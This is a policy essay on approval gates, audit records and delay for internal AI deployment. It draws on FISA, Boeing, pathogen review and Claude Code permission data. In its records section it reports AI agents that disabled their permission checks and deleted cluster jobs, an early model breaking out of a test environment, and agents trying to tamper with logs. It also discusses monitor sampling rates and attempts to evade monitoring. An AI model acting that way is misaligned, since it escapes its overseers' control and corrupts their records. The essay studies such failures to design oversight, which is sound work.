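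So the court approved either all or 61% of the applications it saw, depending on who counted. The 61% figure is better evidence that the judges read the applications, but it doesn't measure how much they changed, because a modified order might drop a whole category of surveillance or only correct a date.

### Errors that the judges could not see

A judge can question only what is in the application, and the FBI agent on the case supplies the facts. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the many people who then handle the request. Field supervisors and lawyers approve it first, followed by unit and section chiefs and more lawyers at headquarters. A Justice Department lawyer drafts the application, the FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the attorney general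 or a deputy signs it before a judge rules on the final version.

The FBI also has a safeguard against mistakes, the Woods Procedures, which it introduced in 2001 after the court complained about errors in 75 terrorism applications. The agent must keep a file with a document supporting every factual statement, and a supervisor must check the file and sign a form.

In December 2019 the inspector general reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four. Courthouse News reported that they contained 17 serious errors, and the Justice Department later conceded that at least two had lacked enough evidence.

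The auditors then reviewed 29 other approved applications to find out whether the Page case was unusual. The FBI could not find the Woods file for four of them. In each of the other 25, the auditors found apparent errors or facts without proper support. The government eventually told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and said it considered four of them material. Another 209 statements had no supporting document in the file, although the FBI later found support elsewhere. At least 183 of the more than 7,000 applications made between January 2015 and March 2020 had a missing or incomplete Woods file.

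Most of these errors were small, and the audit doesn't establish that most of the surveillance was unjustified. But it does show that a long line of approvers can all rely on the same unchecked facts. Supervisors had signed to confirm that they had reviewed the files, but the files generally didn't show how thorough the reviews were. The FBI and the Justice Department accepted all ten of the auditors' recommendations, and by July 2021 they had made enough changes to settle five of them.

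Approvers of a large agent run would likewise depend on the applicant's description of it. If a team mistakenly described an internet-connected environment as offline, as happened in Anthropic's hacking tests, a safety officer, a chief executive and an outside panel might all approve the run.

### Three pathogen projects in five years

In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review before funding. Staff at the funding agency, usually the National Institutes of Health (NIH), looked for proposals that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, use or transfer an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a germ that could cause a pandemic and that someone had made more transmissible or more deadly. Staff sent those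 proposals to a department committee, which advised on whether to fund them.

By January 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the policy set no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, so staff could interpret it in different ways. The policy also left out much vaccine work, the collection of viruses from nature, and research that the department didn't fund. The staff who decided which proposals needed review worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research.

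One project that never reached the committee was a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that worked with a laboratory in Wuhan on bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided that it did not need the review. They added a condition instead, under which EcoHealth had to stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The health department's inspector general later found that a progress report due in 2019 had arrived nearly two years late and that NIH had not followed up in time. NIH also said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with an altered virus became sicker, which EcoHealth disputed. (The viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.)

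A 2024 policy was meant to fix the trigger for review. It defined a reasonably anticipated outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", even if they were far from certain, and it required researchers and their institutions to screen the work as well. President Trump ordered a replacement the day before the policy was due to take effect in May 2025, so the 2024 policy was never properly tested.

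Stix and colleagues count dangerous pathogens among the closest parallels to AI, because harm from either can spread quickly and widely and is hard to reverse. The parallel is also a problem for supporters of approval, because a committee that receives three cases in five years can have almost no effect, even if it is expert, independent and careful. Loose definitions make review easy to escape, and in the pathogen case the people who applied the definition had a reason to read it narrowly.

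### Boeing's own approvers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked under this arrangement, and an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

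The aircraft had new flight-control software, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane might stall. In Boeing's original design, MCAS could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, Boeing did not send the FAA any certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who set pilot training requirements did not.

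Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, killing 346 people. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Refusing to approve a new aircraft is hard, and withdrawing approval from hundreds already in service is harder. An AI company would face a similar difficulty in withdrawing approval for a model that all its researchers depend on.

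The employees who approved Boeing's work on the FAA's behalf were also under pressure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must now also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. In 2022, the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years instead of the usual five. Boeing has still had problems since these changes. A panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, though the fault was in how workers had assembled the plane, not in the approval of its design.

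Company approval with outside evaluators, as at Anthropic and OpenAI, resembles the old Boeing system in that the company has most of the knowledge and there are few outsiders. MCAS became dangerous because of a change Boeing made after the original assessment. Similarly, an AI team might win approval for agents with read-only access to the training cluster and later let them edit files. Whoever approved the read-only access has to be told about that change.

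### Sign-off on software changes

Most large companies have rules for who must approve a change to working software. In some, a teammate reviews the new code. Others send each change to a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that approves releases. DORA, a research programme that now belongs to Google, has surveyed software professionals about these practices for more than a decade.

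The 2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report found that organisations requiring approval from outside the team were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, which release software changes slowly and recover slowly from failures. It found no evidence that more formal approval went with fewer failed changes. Its explanation was that slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together. A bigger release has more parts that can go wrong, and it is harder to work out which one did. A manager reading a summary is also unlikely to find a bug that the programmer missed.

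DORA recommends review by another team member, with automatic tests on every change. This is good advice for an AI company's routine work, where a committee that approved each data filter would probably do little except add delay.

DORA's findings come from surveys, though, and a company with unreliable software may have set up its board because of earlier failures. More importantly, most software failures are reversible. If a release breaks a website, engineers can restore the old version within minutes, so it makes sense to release quickly and fix what breaks, but nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights. DORA's research is therefore a strong argument against approval boards for ordinary changes, but a fairly weak one against using them for rare, irreversible actions.

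### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022 Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review models before release. It tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without the safety board's approval. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site that summarised a *New Yorker* investigation. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that it had.

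The board of directors also had trouble learning what the safety board had decided. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one.

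Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Accounts differ on whether the board reviewed the model anyway. Murati was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

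These accounts come mostly from people who had fallen out with Altman, and they concern releases to users, not internal deployment. But Microsoft confirmed the India test, so that account is hard to dispute. The safety board had no way to stop a partner that already had a working copy of the model, and no reliable way to reach the directors who might have objected, so this was not a case of an approver who approved the test carelessly.

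### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it ran most commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August.

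The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after they had answered 50 or more requests. An automated check that uses another AI model blocked 89% of the same commands.

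Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was justifying a decision to replace the requests with that automated check. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so an engineer guarding a real database might do much better than 13.6%. The low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over the session, because they were the same at the beginning and the end.

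Users were much pickier when Claude presented a plan for a whole piece of work, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections surely had nothing to do with safety, since a user may just want the work done differently. Even so, people evidently read requests that are rare and matter to them.

### What a high approval rate can mean

Suppose two companies each plan 100 agent runs, ten of them dangerous. At the first company, teams know the approver is strict, so they drop nine of the dangerous plans before applying. The approver receives 91 applications and refuses the one dangerous run. At the second company, teams apply for all 100 runs, and a careless approver refuses one dangerous run and allows the other nine. Both companies approve about 99% of applications, but the first has no dangerous runs and the second has nine.

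An approval rate therefore reveals very little without other data. The table lists some that would help to tell these two companies apart.

| What to measure | Careless approver | Strict approver whom teams expect to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Fake dangerous requests planted among real ones | Most get through | The approver catches most |
| Drafts that change after the approver's questions | Few | Many, at least in the early years |
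| Serious faults found by auditing approved requests at random | Many | Few |
| Plans that teams drop or shrink before they apply | Few | Many |

Planting fake requests is the most direct test, and Anthropic used it on its testers. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real luggage, so managers can see which screeners notice. The method suits busy approvers better than it suits a panel, which might receive only ten fake applications a year. Even if the panel caught all ten, it could still be missing up to about a quarter of dangerous applications, because a panel that missed that many would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time.

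The surveillance court's two sets of figures are an example of the second measure, and the audit of 29 applications is an example of the third. Judges changed or refused 39% of drafts, so they were clearly paying attention, but nobody had properly checked the facts in the applications they reviewed. A government that published only one of these measures would give a misleading picture of the court.

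None of these measures covers work that should have gone to an approver but never did, like the India test. To find such work, somebody has to compare the applications with what the company ran. The pathogen committee would have needed a list of the proposals that NIH staff had decided not to send, with their reasons.

### Repairs with some evidence behind them

An approver who hears only one side can appoint someone to argue the other. The surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to do this since 2015. It did so in 2018, when it reviewed the FBI's rules for searching messages the government had already collected. The judge ruled that the rules broke the law because the FBI kept no separate record of which searches concerned Americans. The government lost the main point of its appeal in 2019 and changed the rules. This is decent evidence that an opponent makes a difference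 on a question of law. But the lawyers rarely take part in ordinary cases, and they would have had trouble finding the errors in the applications to surveil Carter Page without access to the FBI's files. An opposing expert at an AI company would similarly need to see the logs and the code.

Anthropic's automated check also limits the applicant's influence. The check receives the user's request and the commands Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations of why they are safe, because Anthropic didn't want those explanations to lead it to a bad decision. Restoring them, along with the results of earlier commands, made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Human approvers could do something similar by studying an agent run's permissions before reading the team's case for it.

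Where approvers depend on the applicant for facts, random checks seem to work well. The best evidence is an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported that dirty factories met the limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and measured a sample of the chimneys again. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. These results support Anthropic's suggestion that a government assign AI auditors at random. Re-measuring a chimney is easier than repeating a month-long test of an AI model, but many facts in an application, such as which networks the agents can reach, would take an afternoon to check.

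When approvers get too many requests, a company should send them fewer and more important ones. Claude Code's users rejected plans 13 times as often as single commands. An AI company could ask a person to approve the plan for an agent run and leave most of the individual commands to software. The software will make mistakes, so a person should still approve the few commands that could do permanent damage. In March, Anthropic's automated check let through 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, and the company advised against using it to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

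Requiring approval for only a few uses also leaves many others without it. In 2025 the FBI made about 29,200 requests with national security letters, more than 100 times the number of applications to the surveillance court. These letters demand customer records from phone companies, banks and others without a judge's prior approval. A lighter process is defensible because the letters can't be used to read anyone's messages, but a company that required approval only for its largest agent runs would need some less demanding check on all the others.

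Exceptions need particular care because people come to rely on them. Between 2003 and 2005, the FBI sent phone companies more than 700 "exigent letters" requesting records immediately, citing an emergency and promising to send the legal paperwork later. The inspector general found in 2007 that many of the letters involved no emergency, and the FBI then banned the practice. Claude Code also has an exception, a setting that turns off all permission requests. Although the command for it includes the word "dangerously", by mid-2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

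One remedy is to make exceptions expire automatically. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorise surveillance without the court but must apply for the court's approval within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop and the government generally cannot use what it learned. A 24-hour limit on an AI company's urgent security work would follow the same principle.

There is less evidence that expiry leads to careful review of ordinary approvals. The surveillance of Carter Page needed renewal every 90 days, and agents were supposed to recheck every fact each time. They made seven serious errors in the first application, then repeated them in the three renewals and added ten more. A renewal based on the previous application is likely to copy its mistakes, which is another reason to check renewals against the logs.

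Finally, when many people sign, each can assume that somebody else has checked. Since 2016 British banks have had to name a senior manager who is personally responsible for each important business area, and regulators can punish that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In a 2020 review by the Bank of England, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the rules had improved behaviour. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator this, so the figure is weak evidence that the rules work. Still, it would be easy to require one named person to confirm that they have tested the central claims in an application, instead of collecting eight signatures from people who have read it.

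A named approver also needs protection from their superiors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that AI companies set up internal audit teams that report directly to the board of directors, as listed companies and banks commonly do. The auditors could examine who approves releases, how staff raise concerns and who can override a decision. Such audits cost less and cause less delay than testing models, and their findings stay useful for longer because a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. But major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit could find a problem only after three more models had been released.

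With such a team in 2022, OpenAI's directors could have asked it how many GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had actually approved. The team could not have prevented the test in India unless someone had also made sure that Microsoft's copy of the model would not run for the public without the safety board's approval.

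## What records would show that the rules were followed

An internal audit team can check an approval only if the company kept a record of what it approved and what happened next. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes a case with no such record, according to a cybersecurity blog's reading of the document (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). An employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a log.

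### One request from application to closing report

The table gives sample records for the earlier example, in which 5,000 agents spend 72 hours looking for ways to make training more efficient. We assume a company safety officer approves the run. The tests and results are fictional.

| Record | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Application | 5,000 agents for 72 hours, with 500 chips for the agents and 20,000 for experiments. Agents can read the training code but cannot change it. No internet access. |
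| Model version | Hash of the checkpoint, filed nine days ago. Hashes of the standing instructions and the list of tools. |
| Evidence | Two-day rehearsal with 100 agents. The monitor caught 291 of 300 planted acts of sabotage. A tester tried to open a website from inside the environment and could not. |
| Decision and reasons | Approved by a named safety officer, because the agents cannot reach outside networks or the next model's training. |
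| Dissent | A monitoring specialist wanted a limit of 1,000 agents, because nobody had tested the monitor on agents that share files. |
| Conditions | A person must agree to any new permission. The run stops at the first confirmed attempt to leave the environment. |
| Expiry | After 72 hours, or sooner if the weights, instructions or tools change. |
| Logs of the use | Every input, output and command, with the time and the agent or person that started each agent. Every job on the cluster and the chips it used. |
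| Closing report | At most 4,870 agents ran at once. They used 1.41 million of the approved 1.48 million chip-hours. The monitor raised 212 alerts, of which three were real. No agent left the environment. |

Everything down to the expiry date has to exist before the first agent starts. At that point, the company could send an auditor a hash of the whole approval file. If someone later softened a condition or removed the dissent, the file would no longer match the hash.

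A company has more reason to leave out dissent than any other part of the record, since it could look bad in court. But if the agents did misuse their shared files, an auditor would want to know that a specialist had raised the problem and why the officer went ahead anyway. Records of dissent might also have alerted OpenAI's directors to the safety warnings that executives reportedly dismissed.

The wording of the conditions also affects whether an auditor can check them. The auditor can compare "no access to the internet" with the network settings and the logs, but would end up arguing with the company about what "appropriate supervision" meant.

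### What a hash proves

As in Wang's filing proposal, the auditor could check that the weights on the company's servers match the hash in the approval. A match means they are the approved weights, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The hash covers only the weights. The same model can behave quite differently with new instructions or more tools, so the specimen also includes hashes of those. Companies also compress models and split them across many chips, and each new file has its own hash. The company would need to file those versions too and record how it made them.

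A matching file on a server also doesn't prove that this file was the one used. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. In general, a checker can do this by running the filed weights on a sample of the recorded inputs and checking whether they would plausibly produce the recorded outputs. Anthropic also put digital signatures on all the text its models process internally, so that it can detect changes. The signatures have already exposed one very rare, harmless fault.

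None of this rules out an unfiled copy running somewhere else. To check for one, an auditor has to account for how the company's chips were used. A company with a million chips has 72 million chip-hours in three days, and the specimen run needs about 1.5 million, or 2%. Records that left 2% of the cluster's time unexplained could therefore miss the whole run. The auditor would want figures that the company did not produce, such as a cloud provider's bills or a data centre's electricity use. Even those would not cover a copy that had left the company, so the auditor would also need the logs of who read or moved the weights.

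The hash is also the same whether the agents improve training or write malware. To find out what they did, an auditor would have to read their commands and the code of their experiments. Staff can describe events that no computer recorded, such as a manager telling the team in a meeting to ignore a limit. The auditor could interview several engineers separately and compare their accounts with the logs. People forget things and protect their colleagues, so testimony is better for finding gaps in the records than for replacing them.

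### Keeping everything and reading some of it

The agents' text would be easier to store than to read. If each of the 5,000 agents wrote 40 words a second, they would produce about 52 billion words in 72 hours. That is roughly 300 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop, although the experiments' results would take far more space. One person reading full-time would need more than 1,700 years to read all the text.

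AI monitors therefore do most of the reading, and they often read only a sample. According to rud.is's account of the August report, Anthropic's monitors read every response with extended reasoning from its common agent set-ups. They read 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. If a model took 100 harmful actions in traffic sampled at random at 0.2%, the chance that the monitors read even one of them would be only about 18%.

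Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of agents by its frontier models. The company's roadmap sets a target of 1 January 2027 for complete, central records of all its critical AI development. Until those records are complete, an auditor who finds no log of a run cannot assume that it didn't happen.

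The system that keeps the log should also be separate from the system it records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the same report. According to rud.is, the setting that turned the filters off also turned off the record of what they flagged, so the usual review missed all of it. But Anthropic had kept transcripts, and when it ran a new filter over them, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

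Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs during the July hacking test, so logs should go to storage that neither the agents nor the team running them can change. A company can also include in each log entry a hash of the previous entry and send the latest hash to an auditor every hour. The auditor could then detect changes to old entries, but not activity the company never recorded.

### What two proposals would have companies report

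Outsiders will mostly see reports based on these records. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, lists what those reports should contain. The list covers any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use it. The table compares some items from the list with what Anthropic published in August.

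| Category | What the paper asks for | What Anthropic's August report offers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from public models, and internal models' share of the computing power that runs models inside the company | Scores for "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 |
| Usage | Types of task, how long models work without human direction, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Accounts of how the company uses coding agents, and of automated review of infrastructure code |
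| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards, how the company tried to break them, and results of misalignment tests | Monitoring rates, and the results of a METR employee's three-week attempt to get past the monitoring |
| Governance | Banned uses, who has access, planned responses to bad behaviour, and how often policies change | Accounts of incidents, and ten controls on access to weights |

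The information about Model 2 is valuable because the public had no other way to learn about it. Anthropic does not plan to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

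Charnock and colleagues pick out four priorities for companies that find the full list too much: the behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and how many changes to its training pipeline human experts review. They want a new report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use the written record against them. That is a bit optimistic, because a false statement is risky for a company only if somebody is likely to see the evidence that contradicts it.

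*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide published by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates harm by a misbehaving model from harm by an insider. For each, the company has to organise its evidence as an argument about means, motive and opportunity. For the 5,000 agents, evidence about means would include how well the model can hide its actions from a monitor. Evidence about motive could come from tests that give the model what looks like an unwatched chance to misbehave, and evidence about opportunity from the agents' permissions. For insiders, the company would report on staff vetting, security violations and how many people have each kind of access. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve.

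Under the guide, a company would file a report when it starts using a system riskier than anything it has released. It would update the report within 14 days if a change undermined its safety case, and otherwise every three months. A 72-hour run could end 11 days before the 14-day deadline, so these reports can't replace an approval record made in advance.

Delaney and colleagues also want each report to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain what it leaves out. Anthropic's August report does the first fairly well. In it, Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong ability to misbehave covertly, then discusses how it might be wrong. The report is uneven in explaining its omissions. Anthropic says in the public version that it withholds certain weaknesses in the monitoring to keep them out of search engines and training data. But according to rud.is,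 it also redacts caveats on six of the ten controls on weights without identifying which six.

A risk report covers several models over months of use, so even an excellent one cannot show whether one group of agents kept to its conditions on a given day. An auditor should be able to start from a figure in the report, such as the number of runs that broke a condition, and trace it to the approvals and logs behind it.

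### Who may read what

The full logs may be almost as sensitive as the weights. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they make the model trained on them noticeably better at high-risk tasks. The specimen run would produce 5,000 transcripts, each covering up to three days of work by an unreleased model. They would also contain the company's research code and every efficiency trick the agents found. Sending copies to several regulators would increase the number of places they could be stolen from.

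| Reader | What they could see | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and internal auditors | Everything, with staff names hidden unless an investigation needs them | Inside the company |
| Outside auditor | The same, plus hashes to keep | A secure system inside the company that does not allow copying |
| Regulator | Approvals, dissents and closing reports, with the logs of serious incidents on request | Confidential files, or the company's secure system |
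| Public | Numbers of requests, changes, refusals and breaches, and redacted risk reports | Online |

Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a separate confidential annex, since details of how a company watches its staff could help a malicious employee. They add that companies should consider whether a misbehaving model could read what they publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by publishing summaries instead of exact amounts of computing power, and by waiting a little before revealing which family a model belongs to. They also worry that news of one company moving a lot of computing power to internal research could push its competitors to do the same.

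A company can keep records confidential for security or to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies. After the summer's hacking incidents, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for its logs. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had neither released them nor answered a question about how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. There are good reasons to withhold raw hacking logs from a politician's office, but a yearly count of such incidents would reveal very little that a thief could use.

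Access to more evidence can change a reader's judgment. Anthropic's first Risk Report (February 2026) rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

### How long to keep the logs

Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Thirty days is too short for internal logs. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it would probably never have discovered it if it had deleted its test transcripts after a month.

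Sabotage of AI research could take even longer to notice, because the damage might appear only in a later model. It would make sense, then, for a company to keep the logs of a research run for as long as it uses any model the run helped build. Approvals and closing reports are small, so the company could keep them much longer. For comparison, American accounting firms must keep the papers supporting a listed company's audit for seven years.

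The longer a company keeps its logs, the more there is to steal. It could move old logs to storage with no network connection. After deleting them, it could keep their hashes and a record of who authorised the deletion.

### Who checks the records

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model, of the technical systems around it, and of the company's decision-making. For an approval gate, an audit of the systems would test whether the logs are complete and whether the cluster blocks unapproved jobs. An audit of decision-making would check whether the right person made the decision and whether any dissent reached them.

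One proposal is for a chief auditor inside the company to bring in outside specialists. The company's own auditors can handle the most secret material, while the outsiders add expertise and credibility. Yearly audits suit the decision-making process because it changes slowly. For the logs, software could check each large job against the list of approvals when the job starts, and alert an auditor if it has no approval. Someone would also have to audit that software.

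The strength of an auditor's conclusion depends on what they can see. Organisation charts and written procedures can show an auditor whether a gate is well designed. To find out whether anyone follows it, the auditor needs interviews and incident records, and usually the logs themselves. If a company refuses that access, Gomez and colleagues say the auditor should offer only "limited assurance" and explain how the missing evidence affects the conclusion. A regulator could refuse to accept limited assurance for the riskiest uses.

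### Staff privacy and whistleblowers

A complete log of internal AI use would include personal information about staff, such as the questions they ask a model about their health or a dispute with their boss. The company could replace names with codes and require a second person's approval, with a written reason, before anyone looks up who a code belongs to. For reports to regulators, Delaney and colleagues recommend totals, such as the number of people flagged as possible security risks, as far as employment and privacy law allows.

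The logs could also help a manager work out who reported a problem. Staff therefore need a way to report problems that avoids the systems the company monitors, and the auditor should check whether anyone has searched the logs to identify a whistleblower. Apollo's embedded team at OpenAI is a poor channel for these reports because it has to tell the company about most such contacts.

A policy Anthropic published in March 2026 gives staff more ways to report breaches of its safety policy and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. California's SB 53 forbids retaliation and requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported. The law's protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on the efficiency team who saw the agents break a condition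 might have to rely on more general whistleblower law.

A whistleblower's report should also stop the routine deletion of any logs it concerns, because the evidence could otherwise disappear before anyone investigates.

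## What delay buys and what it costs

Approval gates and waiting periods slow a company's research, but usually by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the previous model lets a company do research at twice the pace its staff could manage without AI, and a new model would raise this to three times. Without a wait, the next model is due in four months, during which the company would do 12 months of work at the pace of staff without AI. If it has to wait two months before using the new model, it works at double speed for two months and triple speed for two, which adds up to 10 months of work. The remaining two months of work take about 20 days at triple speed, so a 60-day wait delays the next model by about 20 days.

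In general, the delay equals the wait multiplied by one minus the ratio of the old speed to the new one. A 60-day wait would cause a delay of about five days if the new model raised the speed from 2 to 2.2, and 48 days if it raised the speed from 2 to 10.

This assumes that the next model takes a fixed amount of work, that the new model reaches full speed on its first day, and that nobody uses it early under an exemption. It also leaves out any new chips that arrive during the wait. In practice, staff need time to learn a new model and some would have exemptions, so the real delay would probably be shorter.

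A wait has a proportionally larger effect when progress is fast. Suppose the next model needs only 90 days of work at human pace. That would take 30 days at triple speed without the rule. At double speed during the wait, it would take 45 days, so the company would finish before the 60-day wait ended. The work would take 50% longer than without the rule, compared with 17% in the first example.

### What the modelling predicts

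The table gives several forecasters' central estimates of how much time the current proposals would gain. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and an "intelligence explosion" is a period in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
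| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
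| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | An intelligence explosion | About a year | Dean and Larsen |

The 126 days are more than twice the length of the wait because the delay recurs with each generation of models. At 20 days per generation, as in the first example, the delay would total 120 days over six generations. Lifland assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, so a real rule would probably gain less time.

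*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the September essay that preceded the legislative proposals, argued that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not provide that much time. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher about the 14 days, likening them to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

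The estimates by Lifland and by Gould and Bostock are fairly close, but this is weak confirmation because both use the AI Futures Project's model. The model tracks "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the research, so the software improves faster and raises effective compute again.

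The modellers have to decide how much effective compute it takes to automate each kind of work. For coding, they first relied on the length of the tasks that models could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers. Another input is how quickly models get better at choosing experiments.

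The results depend heavily on such inputs. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which models improve more slowly at judging whether a good test result will matter in real use. This moved the modelled automation of white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Those 20 months are nearly five times the delay that Gould and Bostock expect from a 60-day wait. A modelled delay may vary less than a modelled date, since it compares two runs with the same inputs, but it still depends on how much each new model speeds up research.

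The speed of AI progress has also surprised the modellers. In August 2026, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think it probably is, and all of them expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such forecasts are far too fast. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of tasks that models can handle at an 80% success rate at 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times the length in Google's. If Naam is right, each new model speeds up research less than the forecasters assume, so a wait would both gain and lose less time.

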